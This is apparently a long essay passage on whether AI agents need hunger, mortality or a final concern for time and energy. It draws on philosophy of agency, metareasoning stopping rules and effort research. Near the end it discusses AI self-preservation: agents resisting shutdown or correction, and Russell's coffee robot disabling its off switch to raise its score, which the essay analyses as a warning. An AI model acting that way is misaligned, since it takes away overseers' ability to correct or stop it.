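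The second premise is harder to defend than the biology behind it. If a woman became indestructible overnight and no longer had to eat, her daughter falling ill the next morning would still be bad for the woman, and so would playing a recital badly after months of practice. She would seem to have norms of her own without having to keep herself alive.

A defender could answer that she developed these concerns as a mortal and still has them. That may be true, but it would mean an agent can have such concerns without being mortal now. Another answer is that things other than a body can fail to persist. Being a pianist is a way of life that lasts only while she keeps it up, and some writers in this tradition extend the argument from metabolism to habits and skills that sustain themselves through use. This makes the premise much more believable. But the argument then no longer depends on energy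 or physical survival, so there is no obvious reason why software couldn't have a self-sustaining way of acting that it might lose.

### Needing something and caring about it

A plant needs water, but few people would say that it cares about water, and even fewer that it cares about water for its own sake. The plant's need is a fact about what will happen without water, while caring about water involves having motives.

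Defenders of the argument think the gap is narrower than this. Many plants close the pores in their leaves when the soil dries out, and by Di Paolo's standard this is already regulation with respect to a norm. A thirsty dog that whines at an empty bowl is doing the same kind of thing with a much wider range of behaviour, and a person who worries about next summer's drought has a wider range still. On this view, caring develops gradually out of needing, and looking for the point where it starts is a mistake.

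This account may well describe how caring evolved, but need and caring can each exist without the other. The plant's regulation works whether or not anything matters to the plant. People care about plenty of things they don't need, such as the survival of a language they can't speak, and Harlow's monkeys solved puzzles they had no need to solve.

So even if the second premise is true, it doesn't establish that an agent must have a final concern for its resources. It requires only that an agent's existence depend on its own activity. Such an agent needs energy, but it may want something else. A man having dinner with friends wants the food and the company, and he may never have thought about his energy balance.

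Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, linked needs more closely to feelings. The subtitle of her essay *Robot says: Whatever*, adapted from a 2018 lecture in Cambridge, denies that computers can have "needs, cravings or desires". The essay opens with a Henry James story about John Marcher, who spends years being considerate to a woman although neither she nor anyone else really matters to him. Boden argues that nothing at all matters to AI systems. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as saying that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

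A need, a craving and a feeling are different things. A plant has needs but, as far as anyone knows, no cravings. If computers can't act for themselves because they lack feeling, giving one a battery to look after won't obviously help. But if the problem is that they lack needs, a machine whose survival depended on its own efforts might have them without feeling anything.

Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a philosophy blog's reply to Boden, agrees that no computer of the time had anything like human motives but finds no good argument that computers couldn't have them. It takes Boden to rely mainly on social factors, and objects that a child who somehow grew up alone would still have motives and that computers might join in social life. It then considers the suggestion that desire comes from how hunger feels. It argues that if the feeling helps to cause behaviour, it belongs to the natural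 world and a machine could in principle have it. If the feeling doesn't, it can't explain why anyone eats. The first inference doesn't follow, because digestion also belongs to the natural world and a computer can't digest food by computing. A feeling might likewise depend on what a body is made of.

In the comments below the post, one reader argues that a robot vacuum cleaner's drive to reach its charger is exactly analogous to hunger. Another replies that a rock rolling downhill and a thermostat also tend towards some state, and that the vacuum cleaner is only a cleverer arrangement of such switches. The second reader is right that tending towards a state isn't enough for wanting. But neurons are also arrangements of simple parts, so he still has to explain what the vacuum cleaner is missing. The self-maintenance argument is at least one possible answer.

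### Do current AI systems have anything to lose?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the 2009 conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They find that a language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. Engineers produce the model by training it, and a conversation doesn't change its learned parameters. The model also doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it is only partly the source of its interactions, since a user normally has to start them.

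"Transforming Agency" calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", but it also argues against dismissing such systems as stupid and expects them to change human agency a good deal. Letting a model run for hours with tools and a memory weakens the paper's objection that the model doesn't start its own interactions, but it does much less to make the model a product of its own activity.

Inman Harvey (2024), who works on artificial life, reaches the same verdict but for a reason that could change. He says that AI researchers have overwhelmingly set out to build tools for people to use, and that tools have no motivations of their own. Boden thought that computers *can't* have needs, but Harvey's reason leaves room for someone to build a different sort of machine, and some people are trying. *OpenLife* (2026) sets out to build artificial life from language-model agents, and takes life-like autonomy to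 mean acting to contribute to one's own continued existence. *Metabolic Self-Organization* makes a small language model use up part of a finite energy budget with every word it generates.

Whether such a budget is a real need is now the main point of dispute. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) distinguishes describing a need from having one. A model can ignore text that describes depletion, or contradict it in the next sentence, but no machine can ignore a flat battery. According to the paper, a machine could have real stakes without a biological body. Those stakes could come from battery depletion, sensor damage, overloaded computation or a task that has failed beyond recovery, as long as the designer builds them into the system that controls behaviour rather than only mentioning them in text.

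In an intermediate case, a program might have a counter that drops by one with every calculation, and the operating system deletes the program and every copy of it when the counter reaches zero. An engineer could raise the counter by typing, just as a technician can swap a machine's battery, and the program's end would be as real as any machine's. So storing the quantity as a number in memory doesn't settle whether the need is real. What happens at zero matters more, as does whether the program can do anything to prevent it.

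Another defence of simulated needs starts from beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that an ordinary woman put into a simulation would still have beliefs and desires, so states that concern a simulated environment can play the roles of belief and desire. That seems right, but it helps less with needs. She might badly want the bread she sees in the simulation, but it wouldn't nourish her, and her body would still need real food. An agent in a virtual world could therefore want virtual energy without needing it.

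Others think that even real energy use is not enough. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) distinguishes a data centre's electricity use from metabolism, the continuous work by which a living thing maintains its own structure and boundary. The model is a pattern that engineers impose on hardware, and the hardware does not depend on the model's survival. If the power fails, the hardware stops executing instructions, but it doesn't die. The paper argues from idealism, the view that mind is the basic reality and that metabolism is how a living subject appears from outside. Few engineers will accept idealism, but they can still accept the distinction between the energy that runs a system and the work a system does to maintain itself.

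That distinction applies to the battery as well as the data centre. A delivery robot with a flat battery stops working until it is recharged, but its wheels, memory and program survive. A starving bacterium loses the machinery it would need to start again. By the strict standard of Jonas and Di Paolo, then, recharging is closer to waking up than to eating, and a robot with a real need would have to wear out and repair itself. Researchers who put an energy variable into an agent and cite this tradition in support are usually claiming more than the tradition supports.

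The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being alive. But according to *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), he concedes that robots with bodies could have real, though non-biological, ways of keeping their internal states within limits. He doesn't extend this concession to self-production. The paper replies that engineers can create self-production too, and cites 2013 work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston as experimental proof. But Friston's experiment was a computer simulation of interacting particles, so it will persuade only those who already think that a simulated living system is alive.

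### Would anything matter if time couldn't run out?

In *This Life* (2019), the philosopher Martin Hägglund argues that someone can ask what to do with her time only if she believes it is finite. If she believed she would live forever, she could put off any project without losing it, and she would be under no pressure to do one thing rather than another. He thinks the same holds for caring in general, because to be devoted to a person or a cause is partly to believe that one could lose it and that it depends on what one does.

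This argument is partly right. An immortal who wants to learn both Greek and the violin loses nothing by starting with either one, as long as both will always be available and she doesn't mind waiting. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to an endless future with no discounting. With discounting, even an agent that will never stop has a reason to do the more valuable thing first.

But many opportunities are available only at a certain time. If the immortal's sister is getting married on the same Saturday as a friend's only concert, she has to choose, however many Saturdays she has left. Hägglund could answer that the wedding matters because her sister's life, and the marriage, can end. That is a good answer, but it relies on the finite lives of people she cares about, not her own. A program that nobody ever intends to switch off would still face deadlines, such as when a user has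 to catch a train.

A limit on time can also matter to an agent that doesn't value time. Suppose the delivery robot's shift ends at six and it has more parcels than it can deliver by then. It has to decide which ones to leave out, and a good decision depends on how long each delivery takes. The robot can make that decision well without minding that the shift ends or wanting a longer one for its own sake.

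Hägglund wouldn't accept that the robot is asking his question, because it works out which parcels to deliver but never asks whether delivering parcels is worth doing. He distinguishes the freedom of other animals, which pursue their purposes without being able to question them, from the "spiritual freedom" of beings who can ask whether they should have those purposes at all. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that finite time is at most one of the things spiritual freedom requires, since being short of time or energy doesn't give an agent the ability to question its own ends. A bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as an agent, is also finite but has no spiritual freedom.

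### Hunger and mortality as designs for AI

*AGI Needs Hunger*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, applies the argument from self-maintenance to what engineers will have to build. It grants that current systems are impressive at recognising patterns, reasoning and planning, but calls them "fundamentally unmotivated" because they pursue objectives that others specify and feel no pressure to persist. It argues that they lack metabolic scarcity, and that artificial general intelligence will need an internal energetic imperative, or "artificial hunger", to produce real agency, self-directed learning and consciousness.

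The paper supports this with theory about how living things compute, and offers a framework, design guidelines and falsifiable predictions for future systems. These are proposals, not yet findings. The three effects the paper promises are also not equally testable. A system that taught itself a wide range of skills without any energy budget would be evidence against the claim about self-directed learning. But if "real" agency means that the system has its own metabolism, no behaviour could count against the claim about agency. The claim about consciousness is even harder to test, since researchers have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine.

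Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed version in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*. They begin with an ordinary reinforcement learner and add two conditions named after concepts from Martin Heidegger. The first, "being-in-the-world", is that the agent is part of its environment, so the environment can damage its sensors, its limbs or the policy itself. The second, "being-towards-death", is that there are terminal states the agent can never leave, and it drifts towards them unless it spends energy to stay away. In most simulated training, by contrast, "death" only resets the game. They define vulnerability as how much changes in the agent's sensors, limbs or policy increase the likelihood of a terminal state.

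From these conditions they derive a drive to keep the body intact and another to influence the future as much as possible. They measure this influence as empowerment. An agent in a terminal state can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero, and they infer that more empowerment generally means a better chance of survival.

Both steps depend on assumptions beyond the two conditions. An agent that will break down unless it acts doesn't necessarily have a drive to act. Most machines that can break down do nothing to prevent it. In living things, evolution supplied the drive by removing those that lacked it. In an artificial agent, a designer, a training process or some artificial form of selection would have to supply it. Christov-Moore and colleagues in effect assume this drive when they call persisting the fundamental drive of an embodied agent. Influence is also only loosely linked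 to survival. A robot that stays beside its charger in a locked cupboard can influence very little, yet it may outlast robots that work on the road.

They also argue that an agent can't be flexible without being vulnerable. If its surroundings can change it deeply, it can adapt to new conditions, but it can also be harmed. This trade-off looks unavoidable for animals. A software agent, however, can be open to deep change without being mortal, because an engineer can save a copy, let the agent change, and restore the copy if the change goes badly.

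Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments and present simulations as future work, so their evidence comes from other researchers. In one line of work, agents that used the state of their bodies to switch between policies did better than standard designs, and the advantage grew in more complex environments. In another, agents that sought only the greatest variety of future actions went straight to food when their energy was low. These agents had no reward for surviving, but they avoided death because it would have left them with no further actions. Their concern for survival was therefore instrumental, which is evidence against the claim that an agent needs to value survival for its own sake.

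Their most ambitious suggestion is that care for others can emerge among agents that share the same vulnerability, without anyone imposing it as an objective. But the experiment they cite as most relevant suggests otherwise. Two agents each had to keep their internal state within limits to survive. An agent that could observe its partner's condition didn't help unless its own drive also included the partner's deficit. So shared vulnerability wasn't enough, even with full knowledge of the other's need. The researchers had to make the partner's welfare part of what the agent was trying to achieve, which is very close to imposing an objective.

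If designers gave machines a stake in their own survival, the machines might act to protect it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* says that a "self-preserving system can be dangerous", and Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents might accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. They cite no experiment that tests either suggestion. An agent that relied on people for repairs would have a reason to cooperate with them, but it would lose that reason if it stopped needing their help.

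## How can an agent decide how much effort a task deserves?

After twenty minutes, the Lisbon assistant has found a connection through Madrid that fits the budget. Another hour of searching might turn up something cheaper, or nothing at all. The search has no natural end, so the assistant needs some way to decide when to stop. The most modest version of the claim about scarcity is that it can't do this well unless it cares about its own time. Researchers who have worked on the problem since the 1980s mostly solve it by assigning a numerical value to the agent's time.

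### When is another minute worth its cost?

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning: what to think about, in what order, and for how long. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz splits the value of a computation into two parts: the expected value of the best action the agent can choose given its thinking so far, and the loss caused by the thinking itself, mainly through delay. The net value of more computation is the increase in the first minus the increase in the second. A program that advises doctors in intensive care may therefore do more good with a rough answer now than with an exact one in an hour.

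Horvitz also imagines a robot that stacks crates. It chooses its next goals by weighing its distance from electrical power and oil, the positions of the crates, how fast it can make a new plan, and its distance from other robots that might need or give help. The robot considers power because power affects how well it can do everything else.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a general theory by treating each computation as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the theory in terms of reinforcement learning. The states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations that may change those beliefs, and each computation carries a penalty. The agent receives a reward from the world only when it stops thinking and acts. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent does it and then continues in the best way, minus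 the penalties for all of that thinking. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose a task is worth 100 points, and an agent that works on it for t minutes succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). The agent hands in one answer and finds out only then whether it was right. If each minute costs c points, its expected result is

$$100\left(1-e^{-t/10}\right) - ct$$

The first minute adds about 9.5 points and the eleventh about 3.5, because each minute removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. After t minutes, further work brings in points at a rate of 10e^(−t/10) a minute. The agent should stop when this rate has fallen to c, which happens at

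$$t^* = 10\ln\frac{10}{c}$$

| Cost of a minute | Best time to stop | Chance of success | Expected points after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Never | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100 |
| 2 points | 16.1 minutes | 80% | 47.8 |
| 5 points | 6.9 minutes | 50% | 15.3 |
| 10 points or more | Don't start | 0% | 0 |

In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) derived this rule for any process whose results improve in the same way. In one of their examples, doubling the penalty for delay cuts the best thinking time from 9.16 seconds to 2.23, so an agent that only halved its thinking time would still think for too long.

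In the top row of the table, time carries no penalty, so an agent that wants only to succeed has no reason ever to hand in its answer. A penalty for each extra minute can come from the user, who is waiting, or from the agent's other work, as the queue example below shows. The agent therefore doesn't need a desire to save time.

### Checking progress and looking ahead

Many programs that face this choice use an anytime algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is interrupted and gives better answers the longer it runs. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, compare two ways of deciding when to interrupt. The agent can fix the running time in advance, as in the table, if progress is predictable, but when progress varies it does better to check how far it has got and decide again.

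Checking can greatly improve an agent's score. If the agent in the example could recognise a right answer as soon as it found one, its prospects would stay the same until then, and another minute of work would always be worth about 10 points. Since it loses only 2 points a minute, it should continue until it succeeds. That takes 10 minutes on average and earns an average of 80 points after deductions, compared with 47.8 for the agent that cannot check. Both agents value time equally, so the improvement comes entirely from information about their own progress.

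The simplest way to use such checks is to compare stopping now with working for one more step. Hansen and Zilberstein prove that this is the best policy when the check itself takes negligible time, the expected gain from a further step never rises as the answer improves, and the cost of delay never falls. Many real problems don't meet the condition on gains. A program may make no visible progress for a while and then improve quickly, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will stop before the improvement comes.

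Suppose the delivery robot knows that route A is worth 60 points and estimates that route B is worth 50. Each simulation of B takes half a point off the robot's score and is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 8. One simulation can't change the choice, since it can raise B only to 58, so the robot stops under the one-step rule. But suppose it plans to run a second simulation if the first raises the estimate. With probability one quarter, both simulations raise it, bringing B to 66, which is 6 points better than A. The plan therefore gains 1.5 points on average, while the simulations take off an average of 0.75.

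Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, show that whenever the one-step rule continues, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also show that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information (how much better the agent would expect to do if it knew everything relevant) divided by the penalty for one computation. If perfect information is worth 15 points and each computation takes away half a point, the best policy averages at most 30 computations.

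On an unlucky run, though, the agent may use far more effort than average. When the evidence for and against an option keeps cancelling out, the agent is back where it began, with the same reasons to continue, and stopping won't recover the effort it has already used. Even a sensible agent can therefore put more effort into a decision than the decision was worth.

Weighing computation against its expected benefit helps in practice too. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) described a program for the board game Othello that chose which moves to examine by the expected value of examining them. The program applied only a rough penalty for computation and didn't care about saving any, yet it soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position. Russell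 and Wefald relied on a one-step rule, but conceded that its assumption doesn't hold in general.

### Where the price of time comes from

In the examples so far someone has simply stated what a minute costs. Now remove that cost and give the agent an endless queue of tasks like the first one, each worth 100 points and each needing 5 minutes of set-up. The agent works without being able to check its answers, and its only goal is to earn as many points per minute as it can. If it spends t minutes on each task after the set-up, it earns

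$$R(t) = \frac{100\left(1-e^{-t/10}\right)}{t+5}$$

The agent earns the most points per minute, about 4.2, if it leaves each task after about 8.6 minutes, and it then succeeds 58 per cent of the time. At that point, further work on the current task also earns about 4.2 points a minute. Staying longer would earn less than moving on, and leaving earlier would give up points that were still coming in quickly.

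So a minute is now worth 4.2 points, though nobody assigned it a value and the agent has no wish to save time. The value follows from the agent's goal and its limit of one task at a time. Economists call this an opportunity cost, which *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* explains as the benefit of the most valuable activity given up.

The ecologist Eric Charnov published the general result in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. It describes an animal that feeds in patches, such as a bird eating berries from one bush after another. The bird finds berries more slowly as it strips a bush, and it should leave when its rate of eating there drops to the average for the whole area, including the time it spends flying between bushes. When bushes are farther apart, it should stay longer at each. The same holds for the queue. With 20 minutes of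 set-up, the agent should spend about 15 minutes on each task, and the value of a minute falls to 2.2 points. With 1 minute of set-up, it should spend 4.2 minutes on each, and the value of a minute rises to 6.6 points.

The agent can learn the value of a minute from its own record instead of solving an equation for it. Suppose it first guesses that a minute is worth 2 points. It then works for 16.1 minutes on each task and finds that it earns 3.8 points a minute. If it adopts 3.8 as the new value, it will work for 9.7 minutes on each task and earn a little over 4.2 points a minute. One more correction brings it to 8.6 minutes. The agent can use the same value to decide how long to spend on unusual tasks. A rare task worth 200 points deserves 15.5 minutes after set-up, while one worth 30 points deserves none, because even its first minute would earn less than 4.2 points.

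Real conditions make the estimate harder. *Performance-gated deliberation* points out that the alternatives exist at several levels (a person can leave a job or a whole career) and that their value changes with circumstances. Animals learn to value the same food differently in times of plenty and scarcity. An agent that averages over the past will be slow to notice such a change, but a stronger desire to save time wouldn't solve this prediction problem.

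Energy works much like time, except that an agent often has a fixed stock of it. Say the delivery robot has 30 units of charge for two jobs, one worth 100 points and one worth 200, and each job succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−u/10) if the robot puts u units into it. It should divide the charge so that one more unit would add equally to either job. The smaller job then gets 11.5 units and the larger gets 18.5, and the last unit spent on each adds about 3.2 points. If the robot had 60 units for the same two jobs, the last unit would add only about 0.7 points, so scarcity matters because it makes each extra unit worth more.

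### Effort in people and other animals

Animals choose how fast to act as well as what to do. Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in 2007 that they set their speed by the average reward they have been getting. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains the reasoning. If an animal earns R̄ units of reward a minute on average, an action that takes τ minutes costs it τR̄ units that it could have earned meanwhile. Acting faster reduces this loss but is more tiring. If the cost of haste is C/τ, as in Niv's model, the total cost is

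$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\tau$$

and it is lowest at τ = √(C/R̄). An animal whose average reward is four times as high should act twice as fast.

This helps explain why hungry animals are more vigorous in general, which Hull attributed to drive. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so its average reward goes up and it loses more reward with every delay, including delays in actions that don't lead to food. The bodily need makes delays matter more by changing what rewards are worth, and a robot that suddenly received more valuable parcels would have the same reason to hurry.

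An agent can also appear to dislike waiting when it is only trying to earn more reward in the time it has. People and animals typically value a reward less the longer they have to wait, and psychologists often describe this with a curve in which the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that an agent with no impatience, which only maximises its reward per unit of time, would produce the same kind of curve. If such an agent otherwise spends 5 unrewarded minutes between opportunities, 100 points that take 5 minutes to collect are worth as much to it as 50 points at once, and 100 points that take 15 minutes are worth as much as 25 at once. Behaviour that saves time is therefore weak evidence that an agent values time as an end.

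The psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues describe the feeling of mental effort as "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of carrying on with a task, especially its opportunity costs. *When do we experience effort?* quotes this passage but rejects the account. On their account, a person who feels tired of mental arithmetic hasn't run out of anything. *Feeling the force* explains that she could nearly always use the same mental capacity for something else, if only daydreaming, and that a harder task has a higher opportunity cost because it leaves less capacity for daydreaming. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, the account also predicts that the cost grows the longer someone works, because the expected benefit of full attention declines with experience of the task.

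Amitai Shenhav and colleagues proposed a different account, the expected value of control, in which the brain chooses how much mental control to exert by subtracting the cost of control from the expected payoff. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* surveys the rival theories and classes this cost as intrinsic, in contrast with Kurzban's opportunity costs and with theories based on energy. If effort has a cost only because of what else a person could be doing, their concern to save it is instrumental, whereas an intrinsic cost would give them something closer to a final concern about effort.

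*Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* tested how people adjust to incentives. Participants worked at their own pace on a task that required mental control, winning money for correct responses and losing it for errors. When the possible reward was higher, they responded faster and just as accurately. When the possible penalty was higher, they became slower and more accurate. The paper's model explains both results as ways of maximising reward per unit of time. Larger rewards made people concentrate harder, while larger penalties made them wait for more evidence before responding.

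The queue shows why penalties should slow an agent down. If each wrong answer also lost the agent 100 points, the best time per task would rise from 8.6 minutes to about 19. Doubling the reward for a right answer instead wouldn't change the best time, because the next task would be worth twice as much too. The model can explain why higher rewards made people faster only if the agent also chooses how hard to concentrate, and concentrating has a drawback that doesn't grow with the reward. The experiment therefore fits Shenhav's account well, but it doesn't rule out Kurzban's, because the drawback might still be the loss of a pleasant daydream.

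*Mental effort and discomfort* is harder to reconcile with Kurzban's account. Participants rated a demanding memory task as they did it. Their ratings of effort tended to fall, while their ratings of discomfort tended to rise. Discomfort predicted whether they were willing to do the task again, but effort didn't. If the feeling of effort measured a growing cost of carrying on, it should have risen, and people should have acted on it. A defender of the account could say that discomfort is the real cost signal, which is plausible, particularly since participants rated how much effort the task *required*, and practice may have made it easier. But then the account would no longer explain the feeling of effort, which it was meant to explain.

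Other evidence suggests that effort itself counts against an option. Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz (2023), in *Worth the work?*, gave two monkeys choices between options that differed in the amount of reward and the physical effort needed to get it. The monkeys' choices fitted a model that subtracts a penalty for effort from the value of the reward, and the penalty depended on how much effort they had been making before. This looks like a preference, though an animal can also use recent effort to predict what comes next. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* found that people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall. Some participants still chose the harder one at times, more so when the prospect of reward increased, and how much the harder task slowed them down predicted these choices. Some apparent differences in attitude to effort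 may therefore be differences in ability.

Time and energy can have different weights in such choices. *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* compared movements that took more time with movements that took more effort. The more time-consuming movements lowered the average rate of reward by about 15 per cent, and did so for every participant. The more effortful movements lowered it by about 5 per cent, and made no significant difference for 10 of the 31 participants. An agent that tried to save all its resources equally would get this trade-off wrong.

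Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed the most general theory of this kind, called resource-rationality. They propose that people tend to use the best mental strategies available to a brain with limited time and computing power. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the time and computing power it uses. This can explain some well-known errors. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting a number they have just heard usually don't adjust it far enough. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, stopping early may be sensible.

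Almost any mistake can look rational if the theorist is free to choose the cognitive cost. The theory becomes testable when researchers measure that cost separately. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* suggests measuring it by how much reward a person gives up to avoid the mental work. This measure doesn't show why the person avoids the work. A student who pays to skip an hour of arithmetic may hate arithmetic or have a better use for the hour, and the theory applies in either case.

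### Deciding how long to think also takes time

An agent that calculates the value of each calculation before doing it may use more time on this than it saves. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, consider several standards of rationality with this problem in mind. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible in any interesting environment because choosing takes time. An agent that eventually reaches the right answer is possible but often useless, like a chess program that needs 10⁵⁰ times the available time to find the best move. An agent could instead choose the best sequence of computations before acting, but working out that sequence is often harder than the original problem.

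Russell and Subramanian prefer a standard called bounded optimality, which an agent meets if its program does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. The program may reason about its own reasoning or follow a simple fixed rule, whichever gives better results. In the queue, "work for 8.6 minutes, then hand in the answer" is such a rule. An agent that follows it has no estimate of a minute's value, because someone else worked that out beforehand and gave the agent only the resulting rule.

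So the agent doesn't strictly need even an internal value for its time, as long as conditions stay the same. If the set-up grew from 5 minutes to 20, the fixed rule would earn only about 9 per cent less than the best policy for the new conditions. The loss would be larger if the tasks varied a lot in value, since the rule gives every task 8.6 minutes, whether it is worth 30 points or 200.

Horvitz and Breese look for a compromise in which the agent plans how to solve a problem but limits how long it plans. To finish as early as possible, it should plan until one more minute of planning would save only one minute of execution. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes without planning and 100/(1 + m) minutes after m minutes of planning. The best plan takes 9 minutes to make and the job then takes 10, for a total of 19. Planning for half an hour would shorten the job to about 3 minutes but bring the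 total to about 33. Deciding how long to plan also takes time, which Horvitz and Breese include in their equations as a small constant, a hundredth of a second in one example. The constant can be small because the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula they have already worked out.

Hansen and Zilberstein do something similar for monitoring. Before the program runs, they work backwards from the last possible moment to find whether it is better to stop or continue at each combination of time and quality. The running program then just looks up the answer. Their method also sets how often the program checks its progress, because each check takes time away from the task.

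People also seem to use this kind of control sparingly. In *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with two tasks, judging the movement of dots and naming the colours of words. Cues indicated how rewarding or difficult the next trial, or the next six trials, would be. Participants used the cues only when they applied to six trials. This makes sense if changing one's level of effort itself uses resources, so that the change is worthwhile when it helps on six trials but not when it helps on only one.

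### Does a limited machine have to want to save resources?

In the 2013 conference paper *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same limits. They name energy, time and input (the observations a machine can take in) as three basic resources. They hold that a machine must represent its limits on these resources explicitly, take them into account whenever it reasons or acts, and be "intrinsically motivated" to become better at using what it has. Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of curiosity rewards a program for finding shorter descriptions of its observations, and they extend it to reward using less energy and time.

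They start from Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, roughly the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. They contrast it with definitions that ignore resources. Under one of these, the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical design that no computer could run. Wang's definition makes scarcity part of intelligence, but only as a condition the system works under. It doesn't specify whether the system must value its resources for their own sake.

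Steunebrink and colleagues give several reasons for a machine to finish tasks with less time and energy. Doing so leaves more of both for later tasks, helps the machine survive, and often earns more external reward. It also leaves room for exploration, through which the machine can learn to save more. And because people have a lot of work for machines and share resources with them, each machine should keep improving instead of settling for acceptable performance. Steunebrink and colleagues therefore conclude that becoming better at using resources "should be implemented as an intrinsic motivation for machines".

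These are good reasons for a machine to track its limited resources and weigh their use against a task's benefits, at least where conditions change too much for a fixed rule. But they only give an agent that already wants the external reward, or wants to complete the later tasks, an instrumental reason to save resources. None of them shows that such an agent would do better if it also valued saving as an end.

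Their best point concerns improvement over time. Someone learning to tie shoelaces may need ten seconds at first and three after practice, without learning any new facts about knots. AERA, a software architecture they describe, can do something similar by compiling reliable skills into faster code. This uses more disk space but saves time and working memory, which they regard as more valuable. A machine that planned only for its current task might never compile its skills this way.

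However, an agent that looks further ahead has a reason to become more efficient without a separate drive to do so. Suppose the agent in the queue could spend an hour rewriting its set-up procedure to cut the set-up from 5 minutes to 1. At its current rate, it would forgo about 254 points during that hour. Afterwards it would earn 6.6 points a minute instead of 4.2, so it would make up the loss in another 108 minutes. It should do the rewriting if it expects to keep working beyond that point, but not if its shift ends in an hour and a half. A drive to become more efficient would push it towards rewriting in both cases.

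The machine that Steunebrink and colleagues describe isn't meant to have goals of its own in any strong sense either. They divide its activities into Work, Play and Dream. During Work it puts all its resources into goals a user has given it. During Play it explores under supervision when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to reach them. During Dream it is disconnected from the outside world, processes what it has stored and compiles its skills. The user's work always comes first. Their case for the extra motivation rests on argument alone, since they report no test of whether a machine that has it does better than one that simply treats resource use as a penalty.

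There may still be practical reasons to build in a final concern for resources, for instance if an agent can't see far enough ahead to work out what saving them is worth. But such a concern can also make the agent less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent has finished the set-up for the last task of its shift and has 20 minutes left, which nobody can use for anything else. If it cares only about the assigned goal, it will work for the full 20 minutes and succeed with a probability of 86 per cent. If it also values each saved minute at 2 points, it will stop after 16.1 minutes and succeed with a probability of 80 per cent.

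## When does it help to make saving resources an end in itself?

An agent that wants only to win at chess still has a reason to look after its power supply. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it can foresee being unplugged, it has a reason to prevent it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he predicts that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning things a system will tend to do unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Unlike Hull's drives, they don't come from a bodily deficit.

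Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources, and says that having more of them helps with almost any goal. Efficiency matters for much the same reason, because a system that improves its algorithms performs better from then on. He also expects rational systems to get rid of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling forever, using up time and energy without being better off by their own standards. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, extends the reasoning about unplugging to damage and lost resources.

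Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a passer-by will switch the robot off first. Its expected score is then 0.99 points. If it can disable its off switch without losing points, its expected score rises to 1, so an agent that only maximises its score will disable the switch.

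Omohundro and Russell meant this as a warning. But if they are right, an agent doesn't need a separate motive to look after its energy, because any goal that takes energy already gives it a reason to.

The argument depends on three conditions. The agent's model of the world has to include whatever is at risk. A chess program that considers only positions on the board can't protect its plug, however well it plays. The agent also needs something left to do that the resource would help with, and protecting the resource has to gain the agent more than it loses. If disabling the switch delays the coffee and the robot loses 0.02 points for the delay, it expects only 0.98 points from disabling the switch and does better to leave the switch alone.

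### What the critics dispute

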